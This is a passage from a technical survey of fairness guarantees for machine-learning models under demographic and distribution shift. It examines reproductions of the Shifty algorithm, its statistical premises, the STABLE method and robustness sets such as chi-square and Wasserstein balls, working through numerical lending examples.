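Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code, which took 80 hours of computing. Their results were close to the published ones and supported the guarantee, but they could not confirm that the guarantee came without a loss of accuracy. They could not compare exact values because the original paper gives its results only as graphs. They published their own raw results.

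They also found that Shifty and the baselines use different kinds of classifier and different optimisation methods. A difference in accuracy may therefore come from these choices rather than the fairness test. Equal accuracy would be hard to interpret for the same reason, since a better classifier could make up for accuracy lost to the constraint.

In theory, Shifty's test works with any type of model, but Buchner and colleagues question whether it does in practice. The original code uses CMA-ES to search for a candidate, which tries many parameter settings without using gradients. CMA-ES takes more time, computing power and data than the gradient methods that most neural networks rely on.

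Rerunning the same code cannot rule out an error in it. Buchner and colleagues found the code complex and thinly documented, and had difficulty verifying that each part worked as expected. Some settings in the code differed from those in the paper, and the first author had not replied to their questions by the time they published.

A second group, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a data set on diabetes and a neural-network classifier. According to the summary published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model in these experiments, and its accuracy was about 3% below that of the other fairness methods. They count this as support for the claim that Shifty loses little accuracy, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that Shifty loses none. They also did not find enough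 evidence that more training data stops Shifty from returning No Solution Found.

### The premises

The derivation treats φ as known, but φ contains two probabilities that Shifty has to estimate from the data: Pr(ξ | T = t) and Pr(T = t | ξ). The stated bound does not account for errors in these estimates. Giguere and colleagues warn about the choice of T, the proportions the user enters and the normal approximation, but they do not include errors in estimating φ in their list of possible failures.

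The omission is sometimes harmless. Suppose Shifty estimates both probabilities from the held-out records, and region b happens to supply 90 of the 400 women instead of the expected 80. The estimated weight for region b then falls and corrects for the surplus. In the example with refusal rates of 40% and 70%, and with 400 men also in the held-out data, the formula gives a standard error of 0.050 while the actual one is about 0.033, so the bound is wider than it needs to be.

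In other cases the bound is too narrow. Suppose region b supplies 5% of 2,000 held-out records but half of the applicants in deployment, and the constraint limits refusals among applicants over 65, who make up 10% of each region. The model refuses 40% of these older applicants in region a and none in region b, so their refusal rate in deployment is 20%. The held-out data contain only about ten older applicants from region b, and the estimate of their 10% share of that region's applicants has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the sample happens to contain 14, Shifty will overestimate how many of the older applicants in deployment come from region b, where the model refuses none of them.

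The spread of φ(T)·H reflects none of this uncertainty, because H is zero for everyone concerned. The formula gives a standard error of 0.018, but the actual one is about 0.036. A model just over the limit would therefore pass roughly 20% of the time, although δ is 5%. An algorithm could avoid this by using part of δ for confidence intervals on the estimated probabilities, or by asking the user directly for each region's share of the older applicants.

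The t bound also needs the weighted mean to be roughly normal, and large weights make this less likely. In the Brazilian experiment, one group makes up 0.6% of the data and 30% of the deployment population. Suppose a model harms 50% of this group and 4% of everyone else. Its overall rate of harm in deployment is 17.8%, above the limit of 10%. The probability that a held-out sample of 500 people includes no harmed member of the small group is 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or 22%. When this happens, the upper bound is about 4% and the model passes. With 1,000 people, the probability falls to 5%.

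Giguere and colleagues recommend intervals that do not rely on the approximation when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality gives such intervals, but with weights of up to 50 it would need about 1.5 million people to reach a margin of 0.05. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who published a modified Shifty under the same title, say they remove the normality requirement. The safety test they describe releases a model if g′ is below zero, with no confidence margin. In practice g′ has to be estimated, so a model whose true g′ is zero would pass about half the time.

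For Shifty, the support condition concerns the values of T. The theorem as printed requires only Pr(T = t) ≥ 0, which any probability satisfies. But the proof divides by Pr(T = t | ξ), so this must be positive for every t that will occur among the people in ξ. Having applicants from region b in the data isn't enough if none of them are women. Even a group that satisfies the condition can be missing from a particular sample. The smallest racial group in the Brazilian data makes up 0.2% of students, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 13% of the time.

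In the medical and census studies, real data violated within-group stability more often than any other premise. The proof needs only part of that premise. For a given model and constraint, the average of H among the people in ξ and the share of people in ξ must both stay the same within each value of T. A limit on differences in approval rates can therefore still hold after a change that affects only the outcomes, but a limit on error rates generally can't. If the refusal rate among women in region b rises from 70% to 80% because their applications change, the deployment rate rises by about 6 points, and this can't be detected from the source data.

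Finally, the user has to enter the right proportions, and δ does not cover errors in them. With two regions and an equal share of women in each, the error in the estimated rate equals the error in region b's share times the difference between the regional rates. If the lender enters 60% and the true share turns out to be 70%, a model that refuses 40% of women in region a and 70% in region b will refuse 61% of women instead of the expected 58%. A model with refusal rates of 45% and 50% would be off by only half a point. The lender can estimate this sensitivity from the held-out data before release, but it still needs some idea of how far off its forecast of the share might be.

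## Testing a constraint when the new proportions are known only within bounds

A lender about to open branches in region b will rarely know exactly what share of its applicants will come from there. It may only be confident that the share will lie between, say, 25% and 40%. Giguere and colleagues designed a second form of Shifty for this case. The user enters an interval for each group's share, and the safety test has to succeed for all the proportions the intervals allow.

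Write q for a list of proportions, one for each value of T, and Q for the set of all lists that stay inside the intervals and add up to 1. For any single q, the weights φ give an upper bound U(q) on g′, just as they do when the proportions are known. The second form releases the candidate only if

max U(q) ≤ 0, with the maximum taken over all q in Q.

### Why the guarantee survives

Shifty needs no correction for multiple testing, even though each of these bounds has a chance of up to δ of being too low and Q usually contains infinitely many lists. Suppose that the true proportions, q*, lie in Q and that the candidate violates the constraint there, so its true g′ is above zero. Shifty can release this candidate only if the largest bound is at most zero, which means that U(q*) is at most zero too. The bound at q* is then below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. The bounds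 at other proportions can only prevent a release, so they don't increase this probability.

The same argument gives a stronger result if q* is replaced by the proportions in Q at which the candidate truly does worst on the constraint. These proportions depend on the candidate but not on the held-out data, so the bound at these proportions also fails with probability at most δ. A candidate that violates the constraint anywhere in Q also violates it at these proportions. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns no model that violates the constraint anywhere in Q.

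The proof assumes that each U(q) is valid. Errors in estimating φ or in the normal approximation can make U(q) invalid, as they can when the proportions are known. These errors matter most where q is far from the source proportions and some weights are large.

δ also does not cover the possibility that the true proportions lie outside the intervals. If the intervals come from a sample, the user can add the two risks. Suppose the lender surveys 500 people who plan to apply, and 33% of them live in region b. An interval from 28% to 38% then misses the true share with a probability of about 2.5%. If the lender runs the safety test at δ = 0.025, the total probability of returning a model that violates the constraint is at most about 5%.

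### Finding the worst proportions

Shifty finds the maximum with a numerical optimiser. If the optimiser stops below the true maximum, the proof no longer applies, because a result below zero does not imply that U(q*) is below zero.

This can happen with the lender's model. Its approval rate for women minus its rate for men is 0.1 − 0.3q, where q is region b's new share. Suppose the interval for q runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the data are unlimited. A search that starts at the source share, 0.2, finds a gap of 0.04. As q rises, the size of the gap shrinks to zero at one-third, then grows to 0.08 at 0.6. A search that only moves to larger gaps therefore stays at 0.2, and the model passes a test with a limit of 0.05 even though its gap can reach 0.08.

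For many constraints an optimiser is unnecessary. Take a constraint on one average, such as the refusal rate among women. Let eₜ be the share of women among applicants from region t and mₜ the model's refusal rate for them. Within-group stability fixes both, so the refusal rate among women in deployment is

M(q) = Σₜ qₜeₜmₜ / Σₜ qₜeₜ,

a ratio of two linear functions of q. Call its largest value in Q c. Then Σₜ qₜeₜ(mₜ − c) is at most zero everywhere in Q and equals zero where M(q) = c. This sum is linear in q, and a linear function on a set like Q always reaches its maximum at a vertex, so M(q) = c at some vertex. At a vertex, every share except at most one is at an end of its interval. Two regions give two vertices and three regions give at most six, so the worst case can be found by checking a short list.

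The safety test must use the largest upper confidence bound, which may lie at a different vertex from the highest average. The margin grows with the spread of the weights, so the bound can be highest where the average is lowest. Suppose a model refuses 46% of women in region a and 44% in region b. Region b supplies 20% of the 400 women in the held-out data, and its share in the new population is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. As that share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the refusal rate falls from 0.456 to 0.448, but the upper bound rises from 0.497 to 0.516. With a limit of 0.51, the model would pass a test run only at 0.2, where the refusal rate is highest, but fail the full test.

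For Shifty's t bound on a single average, checking all the vertices of Q is still enough. Each weighted value φ(T)·H is a linear function of q divided by the same sum, Σₜ qₜeₜ. The standard deviation of these linear functions is convex in q, so the proportions at which the bound is at most a given number c form a convex set. Therefore, if the bound is at most c at every vertex, it is at most c throughout Q.

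This fails when a constraint compares two groups that are spread differently over the regions. An example is the earlier model that treats women and men in the same region identically but approves fewer people in region b, where more of the applicants are women. Its gap is 0.035 when region b supplies 5% or 95% of applicants, but 0.16 when it supplies 50%. Testing only at the two ends of the interval would miss the larger gap between them, even with unlimited data.

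One safe remedy is to cut Q into small pieces. Within each piece, the highest upper bound on the men's rate and the lowest lower bound on the women's rate both occur at its vertices, and their difference is at least as large as any bound on the gap inside the piece. The calculation must then be repeated with men and women swapped. The result may be slightly too high but never too low. With two regions, pieces one percentage point wide require at most 100 checks, but with ten regions there would be too many pieces to check.

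### What wider intervals cost

With unlimited data, the lender's model meets its limit of 0.05 only if region b supplies between one-sixth and one-half of applicants. With limited data, the range is narrower. Suppose the held-out data contain 10,000 women and 10,000 men, 20% of them from region b, with approval rates that match the true ones. Suppose also that the test divides δ = 0.05 equally among the four ends of the two confidence intervals. The model passes only if the lender's interval for region b's share lies between about 24% and 41%. With 2,500 women and 2,500 men, that interval must lie between about 32% and 34%.

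The model needs data from about 8,000 women and 8,000 men to pass with an interval from 25% to 40%, and about 50,000 of each with an interval from 20% to 45%. If the interval extends beyond 50%, the model cannot pass with any amount of data, because it violates the constraint for some proportions in the interval. The algorithm must then find a model with smaller regional gaps or return No Solution Found.

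An interval from 0 to 1 means that nothing is known about the shares. Since half the applicants in each region are women, the approval rates of women and men would then have to differ by at most 0.05 in each region. The test at q = 1 would use only the applicants from region b, who make up a fifth of the data.

A model that approves nobody passes a limit on the approval gap however wide the intervals are. H is zero for everyone, so the weighted values have no spread and the bound on the gap is zero. A model that approves everyone also has no gap, but its weighted values vary because the weights do. With region b's share at 60%, it would need about 8,000 women and 8,000 men to pass. Wide intervals can therefore lead to fair but useless models, as well as to No Solution Found.

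### Experiments with an unknown shift

Giguere and colleagues tested the second form on the census and university data they used for known shifts. They gave Shifty only the intervals, then chose the deployment proportions within those intervals that maximised unfairness. They report that Shifty's guarantees held in practice and that existing methods did not avoid bias under demographic shift.

This test is hard but fair for Shifty, because its guarantee covers every set of proportions in Q. For the other methods, it is harsher than real use, because they were not given the intervals. For example, the lender's model would count as a failure for an interval from 15% to 50%, although it violates the limit only at proportions below one-sixth, which make up about 5% of that interval. A high failure rate at the worst proportions therefore does not show how often a method would fail at the proportions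 that actually occur.

### Holding the prediction rate near a target

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* takes another approach to unknown proportions, with a method called STABLE. Here the shifting attribute is the protected attribute itself, which has two groups. Under within-group stability, a change in group 1's share π changes only the overall approval rate, which follows the line Φ(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀), where r₀ and r₁ are the groups' approval rates. STABLE is meant to keep this line flat and close to a target rate t, which by default is the average prediction of an unconstrained model.

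To do this, it limits the squared distance (Φ(π) − t)², averaged over shares π spread evenly across a range such as 2% to 98%. Call the limit κ. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of π over the range, the average is exactly

σ²(r₁ − r₀)² + (Φ(μ) − t)².

The first term penalises the difference between the groups' approval rates, and the second penalises the distance of the average rate from the target. With a target of t = 0.50 and a range from 2% to 98%, a model that approves 52% of one group and 48% of the other scores 0.00012. A model that approves both groups at the same rate of 55% scores 0.0025, about twenty times as much.

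STABLE first assembles a set of simple models, then chooses weights for averaging their predictions. In the experiments, the simple models were 30 logistic regressions, each trained on data reweighted to a different π, and two constant predictors, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0. Most settings also included 20 regressions trained on data with some labels flipped.

The approval rate of such a mixture is linear in the weights α. Let A be the table of estimated rates, with one row for each of m sampled values of π and one column for each simple model. The constraint becomes

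‖Aα − t·1‖ ≤ √(mκ),

where 1 is a column of ones. STABLE minimises the weighted average of the simple models' losses subject to this limit and to weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global optimum. The weighted average of the losses is never below the loss of the mixture itself, but the two differ, so the chosen mixture may not be the most accurate one that meets the constraint.

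A solution always exists, because giving the constant 1 a weight of t and the constant 0 a weight of 1 − t predicts t for everyone, which makes the rate t in any population. The rate of actual approvals matches these predictions only if the user approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability, so two applicants with identical records could get different answers.

### A bound instead of a test

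The main theorem says that, with a chosen probability, the following holds for every π in the range at once:

|Φ(π) − t| ≤ (√κ + eₙ + √eₘ) · (1 + |π − μ|/σ).

Here eₙ allows for the limited number of records n, and eₘ for using m sampled values of π instead of the whole range. Choosing the weights on the same n records is valid because the error for a mixture cannot exceed the largest error among the simple models. The theorem also requires the simple models to be fixed before those records are drawn, but the algorithm as printed trains them on the same records.

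The constants are large. With m = 60, as in the experiments, a range from 2% to 98%, and a total failure probability of 5% split equally between the two errors, √eₘ is 0.16. Even with unlimited records, the theorem would guarantee only that the approval rate is within 0.16 of the target at π = 0.5 and within 0.44 at the ends of the range. With 20,000 records and weights of up to 3, these bounds rise to about 0.27 and 0.74. The part due to eₘ can be avoided, because the formula above gives the average over the range exactly, without sampling.

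A safety test lets its user set the limit in advance and returns No Solution Found if the data cannot support it, whereas STABLE always returns a model. STABLE enforces κ on the sample, and the theorem bounds how far the model may exceed κ in the population, so scarce data lead to a weaker guarantee. A guarantee that the rate is within 0.27 of its target is of little use to a lender with a legal limit of 0.05. The lender could, however, treat STABLE's mixture as a candidate and run a safety test on fresh data. Since Φ is linear in π, testing the two ends of the range of π would be enough.

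STABLE does not solve the lender's original problem either. In that problem, the constraint compares women with men, but the regional shares change. A mixture that is stable when the share of women changes may still have gaps between women and men within regions, and these gaps may offset each other only at the source's regional shares.

### Results for STABLE and Shifty

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* reports experiments on the Adult Census data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records for predicting reoffending. The constraints were demographic parity and equal true positive rates. For equal true positive rates, π is the share of group 1 among people with a positive outcome. The experiments simulated the shifts by reweighting the test data. They covered ten fairness limits from 0.005 to 0.15, with ten random repetitions of each.

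STABLE's prediction rate stayed closest to the target in all four settings, but STABLE optimises this quantity and the other methods had no target. The results on accuracy and group differences were more mixed. On COMPAS, STABLE did better than Fairlearn and PostProc, which adjusts the predictions of a trained model. On the census data, all three methods were within 0.005 of each other in accuracy under equal true positive rates, but under demographic parity STABLE lost more accuracy than the others when the limit was strict.

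A further experiment used real differences between populations. The methods learned to predict high incomes from 80,000 Californian records, and the test data came from 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. For demographic parity with a limit of 0.01, the averages over five repetitions were:

| Method | Accuracy | Difference between groups | Largest distance from target in any state |
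|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Fairlearn | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| PostProc | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Shifty, unknown shift | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Only Shifty kept the difference between the groups within the limit on average, and its accuracy was about a tenth lower. Among the other methods, STABLE came closest to the limit and was slightly more accurate than the rest, but its difference was still five times the limit. When the constraint was equal true positive rates, the difference was 0.003 for Shifty and 0.022 for STABLE, with accuracies of 0.640 and 0.765.

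Shifty's low accuracy, tiny group difference and large distance from the target are what one would expect from a model that makes hardly any positive predictions, and such a model passes the test however wide the intervals are. On the other data sets, Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 0.5 for COMPAS and was up to 0.3 below the unconstrained model's for the census data, and its distance from the target grew as the limit became stricter. A lack of positive predictions cannot explain the lower accuracy on the census data, because a model that made none would be right about 76% of the time, the share of people in the data who earn $50,000 or less. Shifty returned No Solution Found in only one of 60 runs on the state data, so a high rate of released models does not show that the models are useful.

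The comparison does not test Shifty's second form on the kind of shift it was designed for. The evaluation changes the shares of the protected groups, which does not affect the difference between their rates, so an ordinary safety test would have been enough for a constraint on that difference. A shift in some other attribute, such as region, would have shown whether the search over proportions was worthwhile.

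The state data can also be used to check whether people of the same race are alike in every state. If they were, a model's positive rate would change with the white share at a slope equal to the difference between the groups' positive rates. The slope and the difference are fairly close for STABLE, at 0.067 and 0.052, but they are 0.217 and 0.040 for PostProc and 0.041 and 0.122 for the unconstrained model. People of the same race must therefore differ between states in ways that affect the predictions, and intervals for the racial shares do not cover such differences, however wide they are.

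## Sets of possible deployment distributions when the kind of shift is unknown

A lender that gives an interval for region b's share has described a set of possible deployment distributions. The set is narrow, because applicants within each region must stay the same. A lender that doubts this premise, or cannot say which attribute will shift, needs a wider set. An ambiguity set is any set of deployment distributions over which a constraint is certified. Write 𝒫 for the set, p for the source distribution and g(θ; p′) for the value of the constraint function when the model meets people from p′. The safety test now has to establish that

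max g(θ; p′) ≤ 0, with the maximum taken over all p′ in 𝒫.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the algorithm returns no model for which this claim is false. This guarantee covers the deployment distribution only if that distribution lies in 𝒫. The usual way to build 𝒫 is to choose a measure of distance between distributions and include every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of the source, which makes 𝒫 a ball of radius ρ.

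### What each kind of set contains

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A ball of radius 0.04 contains every population you can get by replacing up to 4% of the people with anyone, including people unlike any in the data. If H lies between 0 and 1, its average can move by at most 0.04, so a 10% error rate can rise as high as 14%.

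Two other distances use the importance weight w, the ratio of p′ to p. The chi-square distance is the source average of (w − 1)², and the Kullback-Leibler distance is the source average of w·ln w. Both are zero when every weight is 1, but the chi-square distance penalises large weights more heavily. It also equals E[w²] − 1, so a sample of n people reweighted to a distribution at distance ρ has an effective size of n/(1 + ρ). Neither kind of ball contains a population with people who could not have occurred in the source data. (Many papers put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square distance, so a radius here is twice theirs.)

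Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that limiting the weight w to at most 1/β gives exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share β of the source. The worst average over this set is the average over the worst-off share β, called the conditional value at risk in finance. If a model has a 10% error rate overall, its error rate can reach 20% in a subpopulation of half the people and 100% in a subpopulation of a tenth. Nobody has to know who belongs to the subpopulation, which helps when the groups that matter are missing from the data. But the worst tenth in this example consists of exactly the people the model gets wrong, and few real processes would select only those people.

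Wasserstein balls are defined by changes to people's records instead of changes to their weights. The user sets a cost c(z, z′) for changing a record z into a record z′. The distance between two populations is the lowest average cost per person of turning one into the other. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) uses this distance because balls based on weights ignore how similar two records are and can fail when the populations do not overlap. For example, if the lender opens its first branch in a region, no chi-square ball of any radius contains the new population. A Wasserstein ball can contain it if changing a record's region has a finite cost. If that cost is infinite, every population in the ball has the same regional shares.

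### How far an average can move in a chi-square ball

The chi-square distance gives a simple bound. The average of H under p′ is the source average of w·H, so the change in the average is

E′[H] − E[H] = E[(w − 1)·H].

Weights average 1 under the source, so E[w − 1] = 0, and subtracting the constant E[H] from H changes nothing:

E′[H] − E[H] = E[(w − 1)·(H − E[H])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of w − 1 is the chi-square distance, which is at most ρ, and the average square of H − E[H] is the variance of H. Therefore

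|E′[H] − E[H]| ≤ √(ρ · Var(H)).

For a model with a 10% error rate, the variance of the error indicator is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a radius of 0.04, the error rate can therefore rise by at most √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06, to 16%. In the population in the ball that reaches 16%, each person the model gets wrong has a weight of 1.6 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.93. For comparison, an increase in region b's share from 20% to 28% also has a chi-square distance of 0.04.

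*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) derives the same expression for the lowest value a probability can take in the ball. It applies the expression to prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. To keep that coverage throughout a ball with a radius of 0.04, the sets must cover about 97.9% of the source population. The paper's argument also shows that the bound needs no model of the features, because the distribution of a single number computed for each person, such as H, can't shift further than the distribution of people does.

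### The dual formula for Wasserstein balls

A search over all populations in a Wasserstein ball would be hopeless, because there are infinitely many ways to change the records. A duality theorem replaces the search with a problem in one number, λ. For the distance defined above, the theorem, which Ehyaei and colleagues state in a more general form, gives

max E′[H] = min { λρ + E[ max { H(z′) − λ·c(z, z′) } ] },

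where the outer minimum is over λ ≥ 0 and the inner maximum is over all records z′.

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of change. For a person in the source with record z, the inner maximum is the largest possible value, over all changes to the record, of H at the changed record minus λ times the amount of change. Leaving the record alone incurs no penalty, so this maximum is at least H(z). The source average of these maxima is the worst penalized outcome. No population in the ball needs an average change of more than ρ per person, so the average penalty is at most λρ. Adding λρ to the source average therefore gives a valid upper bound for every λ, and the best λ makes the bound exact.

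Suppose scores are whole numbers and a model refuses everyone who scores below 60. In the source, 30% score below 60, 5% score exactly 60, 5% score 61 and the rest score at least 70. Let the distance from the source be the average number of points by which people's scores change, and let the radius be 0.1 points. Moving everyone at 60 down to 59 uses 0.05 points. The remaining 0.05 is enough to move half of those at 61 down to 59. The refusal rate therefore rises to at most 37.5%.

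The formula gives the same answer at λ = 0.5. The budget term is 0.05, people whom the model already refuses contribute 0.30, and those at 60 contribute 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025. Everyone else contributes nothing, because the penalty for moving them to a refusal is at least as large as the amount the refusal adds. The sum is 0.375. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball therefore depends on how many people are close to the cutoff, whereas the worst case over a chi-square ball depends only on how many people the model refuses.

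### What the lender loses by dropping structure

In the lender's example, region b's share rises from 20% to 60%, which gives weights of 0.5 and 3 and a chi-square distance of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. The approval rate for women in the test data is 0.54, and the approval indicator has a standard deviation of 0.498. A ball of radius 1 therefore contains populations where the approval rate for women is anywhere from about 0.04 to 1 (the calculated upper bound is above 1, but a rate cannot be). When the shift is known, the approval rate for women is 0.42.

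Other balls do little better. For each kind of set, the table gives the smallest size that contains the lender's shift and the approval rates for women that a set of that size allows.

| Set | Smallest size that contains the shift | Possible approval rates for women |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ball | radius 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.94 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | radius 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.93 |
| Chi-square ball | radius 1 | 0.04 to 1 |
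| Subpopulations above a minimum size | one-third of the source | 0 to 1 |
| Known regional shares | – | 0.42 |

The ranges are wide because the worst population in each set depends on the model's decisions. At the lower end of the range for the chi-square ball, women the model refuses each have a weight of 2.1, and women it approves each have a weight of 0.08. Opening branches in region b would not select applicants according to the model's decisions.

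The loss is even clearer for the constraint itself, which limits the difference between women's and men's approval rates to 0.05. The rates in the test data are 54% and 50%. With a separate chi-square ball for each sex, the model passes only if the radius is at most about 0.0001, even with unlimited data. Increasing region b's share from 20% to 20.4% shifts the distribution by that distance. But when only the regional shares change, the model meets the constraint until region b supplies half of the applicants, a distance of 0.56.

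In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) likewise warn that balls around the whole joint distribution may be too conservative. Such a ball is most useful when the constraint holds with a wide margin on the source distribution and the expected change is small.

### Adding sampling error

So far the source averages have been exact, but a safety test has to estimate them. For a yes-or-no H with source rate h, the worst rate in a chi-square ball is

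h + √(ρ·h(1 − h)),

or 1 if h is at least 1/(1 + ρ). This worst rate rises with h. The algorithm can therefore compute an upper confidence bound on h from the held-out data, put it into the formula and release the model if the result is at most the limit. The only random error is in the estimate of h, so δ needs no correction for the infinitely many distributions in the ball.

If the model makes errors on 10% of 400 held-out people, the t bound on h is 0.125, and the bound on the worst rate is 0.191. With 10,000 people, these bounds fall to 0.105 and 0.166. More data would bring the bound on the worst rate down to 0.16 but no further.

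When H can take many values, its variance is unknown as well. A dual formula from Duchi and Namkoong removes the need to estimate it separately. For any number η, the worst average in the ball is at most

η + √(1 + ρ) · √( E[(H − η)₊²] ),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The best η makes this exact. For the 10% error rate and a radius of 0.04, the best η is −1.4 and the result is again 0.16. An algorithm can choose η with the data it uses to select the candidate, then use the held-out data to bound the one average that remains. A poor choice of η makes the test stricter than necessary but never invalid.

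Some sets also make learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of balls that penalise large weights in proportion to wᵏ. With the chi-square distance (k = 2), the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks at the usual rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. With k = 1.5, the rate is about 1/∛n, so halving the gap takes roughly eight times the data instead of four. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

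### Two radii with different purposes

Papers on robust methods use the word "radius" for two quantities. One of them accounts for sampling error. If the ball is centred on the held-out sample and has a radius of t²/n, the chi-square formula gives

H̄ + √( (t²/n) · s² ) = H̄ + t · s/√n,

which is the ordinary t bound. At δ = 0.05 this radius is about 0.0068 for 400 people and 0.00027 for 10,000. A test with such a radius certifies the constraint for the source population, however often its description mentions robustness to other distributions.

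The other radius accounts for a real difference between the source and deployment. It does not depend on n, because collecting more records of old applicants does not make new applicants resemble them. The lender's shift, for example, has a distance of 1 whether the lender holds 400 records or 400,000. Duchi and Namkoong state that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the goal is good performance on the source, but stays fixed if the goal is robustness to shift.

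A test for deployment has to account for both sampling error and the shift. The calculation with 400 people bounded h first and then applied the fixed radius. For Wasserstein balls, Ehyaei and colleagues use a total radius of ρ + C/√n. The constant C depends on the required confidence and on the number and range of the model's parameters, so it may be large for a complex model.

### Where the radius could come from

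A weakness of using a fixed radius is that it cannot be determined from source data. Suppose two lenders have identical records, but one will keep serving the same population while the other will open branches in a region where applicants are very different. Any procedure that uses only the records must give both the same radius. Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose the distance and radius an important open question, and Cauchois and colleagues say that how much robustness to require is perhaps the most glaring question they leave unanswered.

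For a yes-or-no H, the choice of radius can be circular. A chi-square ball around the distribution of H is an interval for its rate, so assuming that the rate stays within the ball assumes most of what the test was supposed to show. The radius adds information only if it comes from another source, such as earlier shifts.

By the same bound, if a rate with source variance v moved by d in a past shift, the chi-square distance of that shift was at least d²/v. Cauchois and colleagues made prediction sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on new images that other researchers had gathered by carefully following the original procedures. Coverage was 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet ones, which implies distances of at least 0.10 and 0.11. A radius of 0.10, which corresponds to a shift that the people collecting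 the images had tried to avoid, would let the lender's approval rate for women move by 16 percentage points in either direction.

Past shifts can be a poor guide to a new kind of change, and a distance between distributions inferred from one rate is only a lower limit on the true distance. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, compare their bounds with changes in American states' census data from 2014 to 2018, but the bounds assume a given maximum shift for each group.

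When no earlier shift has been recorded, variation within the source data may serve as a substitute. Cauchois and colleagues look for large subsets of the validation data on which their prediction sets do badly, and choose a radius that restores coverage there. On the new image collections, all three search strategies they tried gave higher coverage than the standard method, with sets that were not much larger. Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by outcome into five groups and choosing the settings that do best on the worst group. Both methods are heuristics, and the formal guarantee still applies only if the true shift lies within the chosen ball. If the shift lies outside it, the guarantee can weaken gradually. For example, if the true distance is 0.09 instead of 0.04, the 10% error rate could reach 19% instead of 16%.

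An algorithm can also report the largest radius at which the model passes, so that no one has to choose a radius beforehand. For a yes-or-no H with upper bound u and limit τ, this radius is (τ − u)²/(u(1 − u)). With a 10% error rate among 10,000 held-out people and a limit of 20%, it is about 0.096. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds at every distance up to the reported radius, because the claims for all these distances depend on the same bound u. The radius makes models easy to compare, but someone still has to decide whether it is large enough. A radius of 0.096 would not have covered the shift in either image collection.

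### Restricting the set to named variables

Much of the excess width disappears if the user can say what may change. Suppose the lender applies the chi-square ball with a radius of 1 only to the distribution of regions. Region b's share can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the approval rate for women ranges from 0.42 to 0.60 instead of from 0.04 to 1. However, the lender must again assume that the distribution within each region stays the same.

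*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) develops this idea for medical models. The user sorts the variables into three kinds: those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution may change given the fixed ones, and those that depend on both. For example, to study a change in how doctors order a blood test, the user keeps the distribution of patients' characteristics fixed and lets the test orders change. The method finds the subsample of a chosen size on which the model performs worst, among those in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data. For a real diagnostic model and subsamples of 60%, patients' ages in the worst subsample differed substantially from those in the full data when all the features could shift, but not when only the test orders could.

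The method selects people by their expected loss given the chosen variables, so it cannot just collect everyone the model happened to get wrong. This expected loss must be estimated, often with a flexible machine-learning model that converges slowly. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for the resulting bias, so the error of the final estimate still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation for large samples, so a safety test based on them would be quasi-Seldonian.

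A set of possible deployment distributions must specify both which variables may shift and by how much. Thams and colleagues give an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any subsample size below 27%, the worst-case subsample contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, since each makes up 27% of its group. This corresponds to a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick one, which no hospital would adopt.

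Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a few parameters. For example, one parameter might be an amount added to every patient's log-odds of being tested. If it lies between −2 and 2, the testing rate for healthy patients ranges from about 5% to 73%, and sick patients remain more likely to be tested. For small changes, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters, which makes the worst case quick to find.

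Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Over 100 simulated data sets, the worst small shift the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with a predicted 86.3%. Searching with importance weights instead found less harmful shifts, under which the true accuracy was 88.9% but the predicted accuracy was 82.1%. They suspect that this search favours shifts whose estimates are noisy. The method's quadratic estimate was slightly pessimistic here, but it is not an upper confidence bound, so a safety test that used it would have to allow for its error.

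A narrow set may not contain the real change. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case figure is then too optimistic and can create false confidence. For example, the lender's range of 0.42 to 0.60 no longer holds if the applications from women in region b change in content as well as number.

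## Fairness certificates for unknown shifts and how tight they are

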